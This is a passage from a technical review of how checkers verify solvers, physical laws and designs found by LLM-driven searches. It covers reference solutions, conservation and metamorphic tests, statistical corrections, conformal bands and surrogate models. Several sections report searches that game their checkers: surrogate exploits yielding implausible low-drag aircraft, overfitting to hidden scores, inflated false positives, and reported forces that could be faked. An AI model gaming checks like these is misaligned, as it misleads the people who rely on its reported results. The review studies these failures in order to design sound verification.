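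The results for Darcy flow show a problem with the reference, against which a more accurate program would have scored lower. The typical error of the best programs was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the two smaller models and exactly zero for the largest. No ordinary solver is that accurate on the test grids, which were 32 or 48 cells wide. On the smooth manufactured problem, a standard method had an error of 0.00028 on a grid 32 cells wide. All the example solvers for Darcy flow used that method, so the trained models had probably learned to reproduce the reference's discretisation, including its error.

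### Exact checks on a numerical method

Some properties of a solver are exact. On a grid, a derivative becomes a weighted sum of neighbouring values, and the finite list of weights either satisfies certain equations or does not. *Mimetic* methods choose the weights so that the discrete system keeps properties of the continuous one, such as conservation. Such weights are hard to find near the edge of the grid, where neighbours are missing on one side.

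de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, searched for them in four steps:

1. The language model proposes only the structure of a method, such as how many rows near the boundary get special weights and how many neighbours each row uses.
2. An ordinary optimisation program calculates the weights, or reports that none exist.
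3. A checker tests the conservation identities, looks for spurious modes of vibration, and measures the error on two manufactured problems.
4. For selected methods, a program rebuilds the weights as exact fractions and checks every equation again without rounding.

The model cannot write down the answer to a test problem because it supplies none of the numbers that enter the solution. The study used 1,200 solver calls and compared seven ways of choosing structures.

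| Who or what proposes the structure | Accepted by the checker |
|---|---|
| Language model, with all measurements of earlier attempts | 55.0% |
| Language model, with an archive meant to keep designs varied | 53.3% |
| Random choice guided by an expert's rules | 50.0% |
| Language model, with only the structures of earlier attempts | 26.7% |
| Statistical model fitted to earlier attempts | 23.8% |
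| Language model, with no record of earlier attempts | 16.7% |
| Uniform random choice | 13.3% |

Feedback from the checker more than tripled the language model's success rate, but it did not give the model a clear advantage over the expert's rules, which came within five percentage points. Over the first 12 calls of a search, only the expert's rules had a best result so far that was significantly better than random search's. The best method came from a run in which the model saw only the structures of earlier attempts, so a high acceptance rate does not necessarily lead to an exceptional result.

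For that method, the exact fractions prove that a certain weighted sum of squared temperatures never grows when the method solves the heat equation. The existing method of the same order has no such guarantee, and a corresponding quantity can temporarily grow by 6.6%. But the existing method is about 69 times more accurate on the manufactured problem, so the new one trades accuracy for this guarantee. De Curtò and de Zarzà do not claim that its family of methods is new.

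These results also show that a checker can overestimate a method's order if it uses only coarse grids. The new method appeared to have order 6.34 on grids of 40, 80 and 160 cells, but 4.67 on grids of 160, 320 and 640 cells. The lower figure fits a method with sixth-order accuracy in the interior and fourth-order accuracy at the boundary.

### Translating an existing simulator

When the task is to speed up a trusted program, the old program can provide the right output for any input. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) used a language model to translate two functions of Geant4, a toolkit that simulates how particles pass through matter, to run on graphics processors. One function calculates what happens when a photon bounces off an electron, and the other simulates the breakup of an atomic nucleus and assigns energy and motion to the fragments. Both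 use random numbers, so the checker had to control these as well as the inputs.

The team ran the old and new code on matching inputs and required their outputs to agree within fixed tolerances. Other tests covered conservation laws, the distribution of outputs from independent random samples, and memory errors. The team also proved in Lean that the rules for dividing up the work processed every input exactly once and with the right random sequence. After the search, they ran withheld tests with other workload sizes, new random numbers, and inputs close to the values at which the program changes its decision. Near those values, a harmless difference in rounding can make the two programs take different branches.

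The new functions ran 13.78 and 23.54 times as fast as the originals, including the time to convert and move the data. For photon scattering, the generated code also processed 14.9% more inputs per second on the graphics processor than a version written by experts. These measurements cover single functions, not whole simulations.

Jha and colleagues also recorded the reason for each failure and blocked later candidates that used the same combination of choices. In a separate comparison, this raised the share of proposals that passed the correctness checks from 55% to 90% but barely changed the speed of the best result.

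Jha and colleagues state that passing all the checks does not prove that the old and new functions are equivalent. The proofs cover only selected requirements, and the numerical tests cover only samples. The old code also sets the standard, so a faithful translation would reproduce any wrong physics in it.

### From solved problems to unsolved ones

Comparison with a hidden reference works only on problems that somebody has already solved, by a formula or with a slower, more trusted program. It therefore suits the search for better methods. If a reference solution takes a month to compute, for example, finding a solver that gives the same answer in an hour would be useful. But the checker rewards agreement with known equations, so a candidate that described nature better than they do would lose points.

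Researchers can develop a method on solved problems and then run it on unsolved ones, where it may reveal behaviour that nobody expected. Simulation scientists have long worked this way. They can still check the residual and compare results between grids on the new problem, because neither check needs a reference solution.

How well this works depends on how much the new problem differs from the test problems. Yin and colleagues took the designs chosen for one heat problem and retrained them on a similar one whose solution varied 25% more rapidly in space. The expert design's error rose from 0.0012 to 0.43, while the error of EvoPINN's design rose only from 0.0011 to 0.0018. But on a slower version of the wave problem, the expert design did better.

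Cai and colleagues tested their trained models on ten equations that had not appeared in training. After reinforcement learning, the share of cases solved in eight attempts rose from 28% to 57% for the 7-billion-parameter model but fell from 60% to 50% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The trained models did well on some equations that combined familiar parts, but none solved the Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow-water waves.

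A method that succeeds on solved problems is worth trying on a new one, but the new solution still needs its own error estimate. If mathematicians can derive a rigorous error bound, they have proved how far the computed solution can be from the exact one.

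## Conservation laws and statistical checks

A checker has no reference solution for an unsolved problem, but it can still reject outputs that cannot be right. For example, water in a sealed tank must not gain mass. Every correct solution meets such conditions, but some wrong ones do too.

### Conditions that every correct solution meets

For the heated copper rod, a checker could run these tests without knowing any later temperature in advance:

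- With both ends insulated, the total heat in the rod must stay the same (a conservation law).
- Reversing the starting temperatures from left to right must reverse the result (a symmetry).
- With both ends in ice water, the whole rod must approach 0°C after a long time (a limiting case).
- Doubling every starting temperature, with the ends still at 0°C, must double every later temperature (a relation between two runs).

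Software testers call the use of relations between runs *metamorphic testing*, a name from the technical report *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) writes such a relation as

f(g(X)) = h(f(X))

where f is the program, X its input, g a change to the input, and h the change that g should cause in the output. In the last test for the rod, g and h both double the temperatures. The method is useful because people can often predict how two outputs should be related when they can't predict either one.

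The rod program with α 1% too small would pass all four tests, because the properties they check hold for any value of α. Adding similar tests may not help. For instance, a rod twice as long takes four times as long to cool whatever the value of α, so testing for this would not catch the error either.

A relation can be wrong. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls this the perennial weakness of metamorphic testing, since testers often guess the relations or extract them from data. For example, mirroring an ocean basin does not mirror its currents, because the Earth's rotation deflects moving water to one side, so a mirror test would reject a correct ocean model. When the equations are known, mathematicians can prove which relations hold.

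A checker can also examine a program's equations instead of its output. Song and colleagues did this for MOOSE, a simulation toolkit in which each part of the input file adds a known term to the equations. Three language models wrote input files, and 41–60% of the files that ran described a different problem from the one intended. The checker compared the equations in each file with the intended ones, without running the simulation. It accepted all 962 rewritten files that kept the physics and none of the 1,313 in which the team had changed the physics. But the right equations don't guarantee an accurate solution. In a smaller comparison, six of 48 outputs that passed every check differed from the reference by more than 1%.

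### An orbit with the right energy and the wrong timing

A satellite on a circular orbit has a constant angular speed ω. Its coordinates u and v, measured from the centre of the Earth, satisfy

du/dt = −ωv,  dv/dt = ωu

The Crank–Nicolson method, a standard solver, calculates each step of length Δt from the average of the old and new positions. If u′ and v′ are the new coordinates,

u′ − u = −(ωΔt/2)(v′ + v)
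v′ − v = (ωΔt/2)(u′ + u)

Multiply the first line by (u′ + u) and the second by (v′ + v), then add them. The right-hand sides cancel, which leaves

u′² + v′² = u² + v²

The satellite therefore stays at exactly the same distance from the Earth, and its energy never changes. *Explicit Time Mimetic Discretiztions Of Wave Equations* (2020) gives this proof for an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, which obeys the same equations.

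The timing is wrong, however. Each step turns the satellite through an angle of 2 arctan(ωΔt/2) instead of ωΔt. If ωΔt is 0.5 radians, which means about 13 steps per orbit, the computed satellite advances only 0.490 radians per step. It is 2% too slow, and after 25 orbits it is on the opposite side of the Earth from the real one. An energy check would not detect this error. Halving the time step would expose it by reducing the lag to about a quarter.

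Shadwick, Bowman and Morrison (1995), in *Exactly Conservative Integrators*, found the same effect in a model of three interacting waves. They modified a standard solver to conserve energy exactly, and explained that all its remaining error had moved into the timing of the waves.

An elliptical orbit has more conserved quantities, but conserving all of them doesn't guarantee correct timing. A solver can conserve energy and angular momentum while the ellipse slowly turns, which a real two-body orbit does not do. To prevent this, it must also conserve the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the ellipse's long axis. Cieśliński's *An orbit-preserving discretization of the classical Kepler problem* gives a solver that conserves all of these quantities and puts every point on the correct ellipse, but the user must still adjust a free parameter to get the right orbital period.

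Some conservation checks hardly distinguish good solvers from bad ones. Cieśliński and Jurgielewicz (2025), in *An explicit integrator uniform in the true anomaly*, compared five solvers on an elliptical orbit. Three standard methods produced ellipses that turned or changed shape, but all five solvers kept the direction of the angular momentum correct to about 16 digits.

An energy check can also reject a good solver. Astronomers use *symplectic* methods to calculate the motion of the planets over very long periods. These methods generally can't conserve energy exactly, but their energy error typically swings back and forth without building up. A checker should therefore look for a steady drift in energy and tolerate small swings.

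### Hidden rules and a visual judge

*WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can write solvers, and uses physical rules as part of its checker. Its 168 tasks come from 61 computer graphics papers and include scenes such as a cloth falling on a sharp edge or smoke rising in a room. The model receives a description and a fixed scene, and has 30 minutes to write the solver without an existing physics engine. A program then tests the motion against physical rules that the model has not seen, typically three to five per task. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol acts as a visual judge, scoring whether the expected events occur in 20 frames of the resulting video. The final score is the average of the two parts, or zero if the solver doesn't produce valid output.

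| Model | Overall score (%) | Best domain | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.7 | Rods and strands, 59.5 | Plastic and complex materials, 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7 | Elastic solids, 61.9 | Rods and strands, 33.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.3 | Rigid bodies, 38.9 | Cloth and shells, 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.6 | Plastic and complex materials, 32.1 | Coupled systems, 13.0 |
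| GLM-5.3 | 23.6 | Plastic and complex materials, 33.9 | Coupled systems, 7.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 22.7 | Rigid bodies, 32.0 | Plastic and complex materials, 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 17.1 | Rigid bodies, 34.0 | Fluids, 9.7 |

Many of the lost points come from failures that any checker can detect, such as a program crashing or running out of time. GPT-5.6 Sol's solvers produced valid output on 82% of tasks and Kimi's on only 38%. When each model is scored only on the tasks where its solvers produced valid output, the averages are about 59 and 45, and the gap between the models is less than half as large as it is across all tasks.

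The physical rules were less reliable on solvers that ran. In one task, moving air should spin a wind turbine and leave a spiral of smoke behind it. GPT-5.6 Sol's turbine barely moved, but it received a perfect physical score because almost nothing happened that could violate a conservation law. In another task, an arch of blocks that collapsed scored nearly the same on physics as one that stood. The visual judge penalised both failures. It was less useful for a falling cloth that looked right but passed through an obstacle, an error the physical rules detected.

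Jiang and colleagues combined the two parts because "no finite set of metrics can capture every relevant physical rule". A person can add a rule for a known failure, such as requiring the turbine to speed up. But a turbine that speeds up 2% too slowly could satisfy the rules and look right in the video.

Some of the rules also use forces and contact distances that the solver reports. A simulation of colliding billiard balls scored 99.5 for its appearance, but the change in momentum did not match the reported external forces. The error may have been in the motion or only in the reported forces. In a long search, a candidate could gain points by reporting false forces, so a checker should calculate as much as it can from the positions alone.

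The model used as the visual judge was also one of the models being tested. Its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with those of human experts, compared with 0.62 between one expert and another. This suggests that it judged the videos reasonably well, but doesn't rule out a preference for its own solvers.

### Comparing long-run behaviour

For a chaotic system, a checker can compare trajectories only over a short time, but it can compare their long-run statistics over much longer periods. It needs reference statistics from a trusted solver or from measurements.

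*Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) describes such a comparison for learned models of chaotic systems. The model and an accurate solver start from the same 500 states and run for 50 *Lyapunov times*. One Lyapunov time is how long a small gap between trajectories takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 1.1 time units for the Lorenz system. The checker discards the first five Lyapunov times and compares the two sets of 450,000 states.

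Different systems can produce similar clouds. The slow satellite spends equal time on every part of its circle, just as the real one does. In *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification*, Botvinick-Greenhouse, Martin and Yang (2024) trained a neural network only to reproduce the Lorenz system's long-run distribution. The network learned to leave every state where it was, which preserves the distribution perfectly if the states already have it.

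Botvinick-Greenhouse and colleagues instead compare the distributions of short sequences, such as x(t), x(t − τ) and x(t − 2τ), where τ is a fixed delay. In a system that never moves, the three values are always equal. The method avoided this failure on the Lorenz system. They also proved that if the distributions of long enough sequences match exactly, the two systems are the same up to a continuous change of coordinates. The theorem holds for almost every choice of the measured quantity x, but a finite, noisy record can only show an approximate match.

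A *power spectrum*, which gives the strength of each frequency in a signal, is another way to test timing. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares spectra by their *Hellinger distance*. If F and G are the two spectra, each scaled to have a total of 1, a standard form of this distance is

D = √(1 − ∫ √(F(ω) G(ω)) dω)

It is 0 for identical spectra and 1 for spectra with no frequency in common. The slow satellite's spectrum peaks at a frequency 2% too low, which a long enough run would reveal.

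Lyapunov exponents measure how fast small gaps between trajectories grow or shrink. The Lorenz system has three variables and therefore three exponents, which are about 0.906, 0 and −14.57. The equations fix their sum at −(10 + 1 + 8/3), or about −13.67, so a checker can test the sum without a reference run. *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* (2026) treats matching the leading exponents as a stricter test than making accurate short forecasts.

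Candidates can rank differently on these measures. In *Watch your neighbors* (2026), one training method reproduced long-run statistics slightly better, while another was much better at reproducing how nearby states move relative to each other. If a checker scores only one of these properties, the search will favour candidates that do well on that property.

### Randomised copies of a time series

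Sometimes researchers have only a noisy series of measurements and want to know whether it contains anything for a nonlinear law to explain. In 1992 James Theiler and colleagues proposed comparing the series with randomised copies, which they called *surrogate data*. These copies are unrelated to surrogate models, the fast approximations of expensive simulations. Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Surrogate time series*, explain the basic test:

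1. Split the measured series into sine waves with a Fourier transform.
2. Keep the strength of each wave but shift it by a random amount, then add the waves together again. The copy has the same power spectrum as the data but is otherwise random.
3. Make 19 copies in this way.
4. Measure how well a simple nonlinear method can forecast the real series and each copy.

If the real series has the smallest forecast error of all 20, the test rejects the hypothesis that a linear random process produced the data. When that hypothesis is true, the real series has the smallest error by chance one time in 20, so the test's significance level is 5%. A test for either unusually large or unusually small values needs 39 copies at the same level.

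The result can be hard to interpret. Schreiber and Schmitz give an example in which a measuring device cubes the values of a linear random process, producing a series with dramatic bursts. To allow for such distortions, researchers make copies with the same set of values as the data and nearly the same spectrum. *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* reports that an early method of making these copies distorted the spectrum and led to false detections.

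The test can also miss real structure. Schreiber and Schmitz applied it to monthly values of the Southern Oscillation Index, a measure of Pacific climate, from 1866 to 1994. At least one of the 99 copies was as predictable as the real series or more so, although the equations of the climate are certainly nonlinear. Schreiber and Schmitz thought one monthly series probably captured too little of the climate's behaviour.

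They also warn that researchers must choose the forecasting method without looking at the data. Otherwise, someone who tries enough methods will eventually find one that singles out the real series by chance, and a language model can try thousands.

### Ten thousand tests at the 5% level

If a search proposes 10,000 wrong laws for a noisy system and tests each at the 5% level, about 500 will pass.

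The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each law must then pass at a level of 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false acceptance below 5%. A correct law also needs stronger evidence to pass. For a simple test on an average with normal noise, it needs about 4.5 times as much data to keep the same 80% chance of passing.

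A milder correction limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of acceptances that are wrong. If the search also contained 100 correct laws with strong evidence, a limit of 10% would allow about 11 wrong laws to pass. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) presents software that applies such a correction to hypotheses that arrive one after another, and prevents an automated research system from running a test without recording it. The record can't help if code written by a language model mistakenly trains on the test data, which makes the results look far more significant than they are.

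Researchers can also test the 500 survivors on fresh data. About 25 wrong laws would pass a second test, and one or two would pass a third. This works if the errors in the new data are independent of those in the old, and if the search did not use the new data to choose its candidates.

Feeding results back to the search breaks the second condition. A checker might have 100 hidden yes-or-no measurements and report only how many a candidate predicts correctly. If the search starts with random answers, changes one at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score, it will have all 100 right after at most 101 tests. But those answers would not help it predict a new measurement. The final candidate would still pass a Bonferroni correction for 101 tests, because the chance of guessing 100 answers correctly is about 1 in 10³⁰. The correction assumes that the hypotheses do not depend on the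 data, but here the search used the scores to build its final candidate.

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measured a milder form of this effect. Language models analysed experiments from which the researchers had removed any real effect. Over ten rounds, each model revised its analysis program after seeing the estimate and the significance of the previous one. Eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments:

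| Procedure | False positives |
|---|---|
| Expected for a single test | 5% |
| All ten rounds on the same data | 9.6–12.5% |
| A new batch of data each round, with the program fixed beforehand | 5.4–7.9% |
| Programs from the new-batch procedure, rerun on all the data, reporting the most significant | 8.8–12.1% |

Ten independent tests would have produced at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The lower rates are expected because analyses of the same data tend to agree. The last row shows that fresh data no longer protect against false positives if someone later picks the best result.

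A search can keep a valid guarantee while it learns if it uses a different kind of evidence, called an *e-value*. This is a non-negative score whose average is at most 1 if the candidate is wrong, so a wrong candidate scores 20 or more at most 5% of the time. If each test uses fresh data, researchers can multiply the scores even when earlier results determined which test came next. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies e-values to searches in which a language model chooses the tests.

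### Error bands with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to put a band around its next prediction. Suppose a neural network predicts the temperature at the middle of a rod, and a trusted solver has calculated the right answer for 99 cases that the network did not train on. If the 90th smallest of the network's 99 errors is 0.4°C, the band is the prediction plus or minus 0.4°C.

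The band contains the right answer 90% of the time. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, and it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. In general, for n cases and a permitted failure rate α, the band uses the error with rank

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. *Conformalized Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) gives the exact coverage as k/(n + 1), provided that no two errors are tied.

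The guarantee holds for any network and any distribution of errors, provided the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. It applies only on average over cases, so if nine cases in ten are easy, a 90% band could be right on all of them and wrong on every hard one.

An uncertainty band for a PDE solution must cover a whole region. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) defines a score that guarantees coverage over a chosen share of the continuous region, including places between grid points. For two-dimensional fluid flow, *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) trains two networks on nearly the same data and widens the band where they disagree. The guarantee holds for any such score, but a poorly chosen score gives bands too wide to be useful.

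Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, use the residual as the score, so they need no solved cases. They propose sending predictions with unusually large residuals to a computationally intensive solver. They guarantee that a stated share of new predictions will have residuals within the band, but this does not bound the distance between those predictions and the exact solution. Their main method also ignores boundary conditions.

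*Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) also uses solved cases, and divides each error by 1 + λ|R|, where R is the residual and λ is a number the user chooses. The resulting band measures error in the solution itself and widens where the residual is large. The paper also withdraws an earlier theorem about chains of models, which had inferred coverage from the distribution of values passed between them. In its counterexample, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2 and the right answer is x, but the first model returns 3 − x. The returned values have exactly the right distribution, but the final band never contains the right answer.

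A search for better designs breaks exchangeability because it chooses new cases by looking at the model's predictions. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, studied this with proteins. A model learns from measured proteins, and an algorithm uses it to propose a new one with a high predicted score. Fannjiang and colleagues restore the guarantee by giving each case a weight, based on

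v(X) = (probability that the search proposes X) / (probability of X in the original data)

The calculation has to account for how the search depends on the measured proteins. It also requires both probabilities, and the original data must have had some chance of containing anything the search proposes. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate these weights for programs that evolved through thousands of rounds of selection.

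A simpler approach is to stop the search, pick 99 of its final candidates at random, and solve or measure those cases. The errors on those cases give a valid band for another candidate picked at random from the same group. The top-scoring candidate is not a random pick, so it needs its own test.

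## Surrogate models as checkers

Suppose a search has produced 100,000 wing designs, and simulating the air flow around each one takes an hour. Simulating them all would take more than 11 years on one machine. A surrogate model that estimates each result in one second could score them all in about 28 hours, and simulating the 100 it ranks highest would take another 100 hours. This works if those 100 include some of the best designs, but a search tends to make that less likely.

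### How a surrogate learns

A surrogate is a formula or neural network that researchers fit to examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a wing's shape, with the result of a simulation or measurement. *Data-Centric Engineering* (2021) describes two ways to choose the examples. Engineers can spread them evenly over the range of designs in advance, or choose each new simulation based on earlier results, which gives a better surrogate with fewer simulations. According to *TripOptimizer* (2025), early surrogates in aerodynamics were mostly polynomials and Gaussian processes, and deep neural networks have become prominent more recently.

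A *Gaussian process* predicts the score of a new design from the scores of similar designs, and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose only one design has a known score, which is y above the average. The process assumes that the scores of two designs a distance d apart have the correlation

k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. For a new design at distance d, it predicts a score of ky above the average, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − k²), where σ is the spread of scores over all designs. At a distance of 0.1ℓ the uncertainty is only 0.10σ. At ℓ it is 0.80σ, and at 2ℓ it is 0.99σ, so the known design is almost no help.

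A *neural operator* takes a function as input, such as how easily water passes through the ground at every point, and returns another, such as the water pressure at every point. The best-known type, the Fourier neural operator (FNO), does part of its calculation on the sine waves that make up the input.

A *learned interatomic potential* estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them. Its training data usually come from density functional theory (DFT), a much slower quantum-mechanical calculation. In *MatLLMSearch* (2025), a language model proposed crystal structures and a learned potential called CHGNet screened them. CHGNet rated 76.8% of 1,479 structures as *metastable*, which here means less than 0.1 electronvolts per atom short of full stability. DFT found 31.7% of these to be fully stable. The DFT test allowed no shortfall, so the rest were not all false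 acceptances.

### An aircraft with almost no drag

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) compares classical optimisation methods with searches in which a language model proposes and revises designs. The benchmark has 103 aerodynamic tasks, each with a surrogate or similar fast model. One task is to reduce the drag of an aircraft whose wings merge into its body, while keeping enough lift.

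All the methods the team tried on this task produced much the same aircraft, with very short, broad wings. The surrogate predicted a drag coefficient of 0.003–0.004 for it, compared with about 0.027 for a reference design. Wings this short create considerable drag just by producing lift, and according to classical theory, that drag alone would exceed the total pressure drag the surrogate predicted. At least five of the ten design parameters were also at the edge of their permitted range. When the team required longer wings, the searches moved to a different corner of the range and found designs with a coefficient of 0.006–0.007, which were still physically implausible. As with the hand-written solar simulator, the search found a new exploit after the first was patched.

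The team could measure the error on a simpler task, designing the cross-section of a wing. The surrogate, NeuralFoil, is a neural network trained on results from a solver called XFOIL. Its average error in drag can be as low as 0.37% when the air flows smoothly over the wing. When a search maximised only the ratio of lift to drag, it found shapes with predicted ratios of 400–700, in regions where NeuralFoil's confidence score fell to nearly zero. The team then required a confidence above 0.90 and added limits on the shape. Under these constraints, four methods, including one based on a language model, reached about 360 after a final refinement on the surrogate. XFOIL gave about 327 for the same designs, which is 9% lower. The gap was nearly identical for all four methods because they had converged on almost the same shape, so their agreement was not evidence that the surrogate was right.

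*HFORD* (2026), a paper on designing electronic components, calls this an "optimization illusion": the surrogate reports that a design meets its target and the solver finds that it misses badly, even though the surrogate did well on held-out data. Held-out data usually resemble the training data, but the designs that a search selects may not. Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, measured the difference for 3,405 wing sections taken from optimisation runs. Of these, 99.6% were farther from their nearest training shapes than 99% of the training shapes were from theirs. (CFD is computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of flows.)

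How much a search suffers from relying on a surrogate depends on its goal. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) compares searches for structures that either block or pass a band of frequencies. A search that relied on the surrogate alone did significantly worse than one that used the solver throughout when the goal was to block the band. The two did about equally well when the goal was to pass it, possibly because such structures were more common in the design space.

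### Keeping the search near the data

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each predicted score. If the penalty is twice the standard deviation, a design with a predicted score of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 9, and beats a design with a predicted score of 12 and a standard deviation of 3, which gets 6. A Gaussian process supplies the standard deviation, but does not by itself guarantee that the true score lies within the stated range. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), the usual proof of such a guarantee requires a known limit on how complicated the true function is, which engineers cannot currently derive from what they typically know. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that too low a limit leads to safety violations, and that too high a limit can leave the search stuck because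 no new design seems safe.

Researchers can also train a neural network to give pessimistic scores. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) describes a method that repeatedly adjusts inputs to increase their predicted scores, then trains the network to score the resulting inputs lower, since those predictions may be too high. Under several assumptions, the trained network's prediction is a lower bound on the true score of the designs that the search encounters.

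A stricter approach is to exclude designs that are too far from the training data. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, optimised the wing and the flight path of a small glider together. They required NeuralFoil's confidence to be at least 0.6 in all the conditions that the glider would meet on its path. To see what this rule contributed, they removed it for a task in which the glider had to land in the shortest distance:

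| | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost (lower is better) | 192 | 160 |
| NeuralFoil's confidence | 0.97 | Near zero |
| Median error against XFOIL | 3.5% | 13%, where XFOIL gave an answer |

Without the rule, the search returned a wing whose upper surface crossed its lower one, and XFOIL gave no answer at 92% of the points tested near the flight path. The rule removed this gross exploit, but it doesn't guarantee a small error. In *ShapeBench*, the search kept to a stricter limit of 0.90, and the result was still 9% too good. Such a limit also rules out excellent designs unlike the training data.

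### Retraining and trust regions

Researchers can also run the solver on promising candidates and add the results to the training set, instead of staying near the old data. *Adaptive Model Refinement with Batch Bayesian Sampling* (2019) explains that they usually place the new points near the current best design, across the whole range, or both. The gain can be large if the surrogate starts out badly wrong. In *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026), a surrogate for car drag had an R² of −18.42 on a type of saloon car that was not in its training data, meaning its squared errors were about 19 times as large as those from always predicting the average. The researchers retrained it on 120 simulations of the new type, then used it to find a design with lower drag, and CFD confirmed the trend. Retraining corrects the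 surrogate where the solver has been run, but does not by itself limit the error at the next design.

A *trust-region* method offers a stronger guarantee by checking every step. *A trust-region framework for optimization using Hermite kernel surrogate models* (2025) sets out the general procedure:

1. Draw a small region around the current design, and use the surrogate to find a better design within it.
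2. Run the trusted solver on that design.
3. If the solver confirms the improvement, move there. If it doesn't, stay put and shrink the region, because the surrogate is probably more accurate over a smaller distance.

According to *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018), the search converges to an optimum of the solver's model if the surrogate and the solver agree on both the score and its slope at the centre of each region. That optimum may be only the best design in its neighbourhood. The method suits designs described by a list of numbers, such as the angles and lengths of a wing. It is harder to apply to programs written by a language model, where changing one line can completely change what the program does.

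### Letting the solver finish the calculation

Lei and colleagues used their surrogate to give a flow solver its starting guess. The solver improves a guess step by step until the residual is small, and it normally starts from a uniform flow. Here it starts from the surrogate's prediction of the whole flow around the wing. A poor prediction makes the solver take longer, but the final answer must still meet the same standard. On 16,399 flows, the solver reached its target residual within 12 seconds in 96.75% of cases. In the rest, the residual was still above the target, so it was clear that the solver had not finished.

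They tested this by designing two wing sections, one for flight near the speed of sound and one for a small aircraft on Mars. Independent CFD runs checked the final designs. One drag count equals a drag coefficient of 0.0001.

| Check during the search | Time on the near-sonic task | Drag there, compared with the best method | Lift-to-drag ratio on the Mars task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CFD for every design | 14.1 hours | 0.3 counts higher | 28.09 |
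| Surrogate corrected by the solver for every design | About 2.1 hours | Best | 27.88 |
| Surrogate for every design, solver for the top four in each generation | 0.8 hours | 2.7 counts higher | 26.80 |
| Surrogate alone | – | 14.0 counts higher | Acceptable designs in four of six runs |

The times don't include training the surrogate on roughly 100,000 examples. On the Mars task, which was far from these examples, the surrogate alone gave one design a drag coefficient of −0.156, which would mean that the air was pulling the wing forward. A person would notice that mistake, but smaller ones can matter too. On the near-sonic task, the surrogate's figure for the twisting force on one design was just inside the permitted limit and the CFD figure was just outside it, although the two differed by only 0.5%.

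Many teams check designs with the solver only at the end. *CANTO* (2026), for example, trained a surrogate on 400 simulations, optimised new shapes with it, and re-simulated the results on meshes of about 22 million cells. A final check like this ensures that the reported score contains the solver's errors and not the surrogate's.

### What a surrogate's confidence establishes

Ding and colleagues, whose survey ranks checks by soundness and by how hard they are to game, give the full order as follows:

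| Level | Check | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving |
| 2 | Executable tests | Programming |
| 3 | Simulator or physical instrument | Physics, automated laboratories |
| 4 | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews |
| 5 | Stand-in scores and learned checkers | Automated research loops |
| 6 | Judgment of human experts | Work shared between people and AI |
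| 7 | Agreement between AI agents, and their logs | Teams of agents |
| 8 | A model's opinion of its own work | Language models as judges |

Ding and colleagues discuss a surrogate's confidence among the bottom three levels, far below the simulator it imitates. Their reason is that a passed test shows that a program gave the right output for that input, and separate machinery confirms it, whereas a confidence score is the model's estimate of its own reliability, based on cases like those in its training data. If a candidate is unlike those cases, the model can be wrong and still confident. They conclude that a surrogate "shifts the verification burden rather than discharging it", because somebody still has to show that the candidate lies where the confidence score is reliable, or run the slow calculation. They add that the field has no standard rules for deciding when to run it.

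The NeuralFoil results support this argument, but they also show that a confidence value can be useful. NeuralFoil's confidence fell to nearly zero on the worst exploits, so it could exclude them, even though a high value did not rule out a 9% error. The argument also doesn't apply to every surrogate. *Reduced-basis* methods approximate a solution by combining a few stored ones, and for some equations they calculate a rigorous error bound for each new case. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* that this takes little computation when the equations depend on a few parameters in a simple way. It takes a lot of computation for Darcy flow through patchy porous material, the standard test problem for neural operators.

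Using a solver instead raises the check only to level 3, which covers both simulators and physical instruments. These are very different checks for a claim about a real wing, because only the instrument responds to the real air.

### When the surrogate only screens

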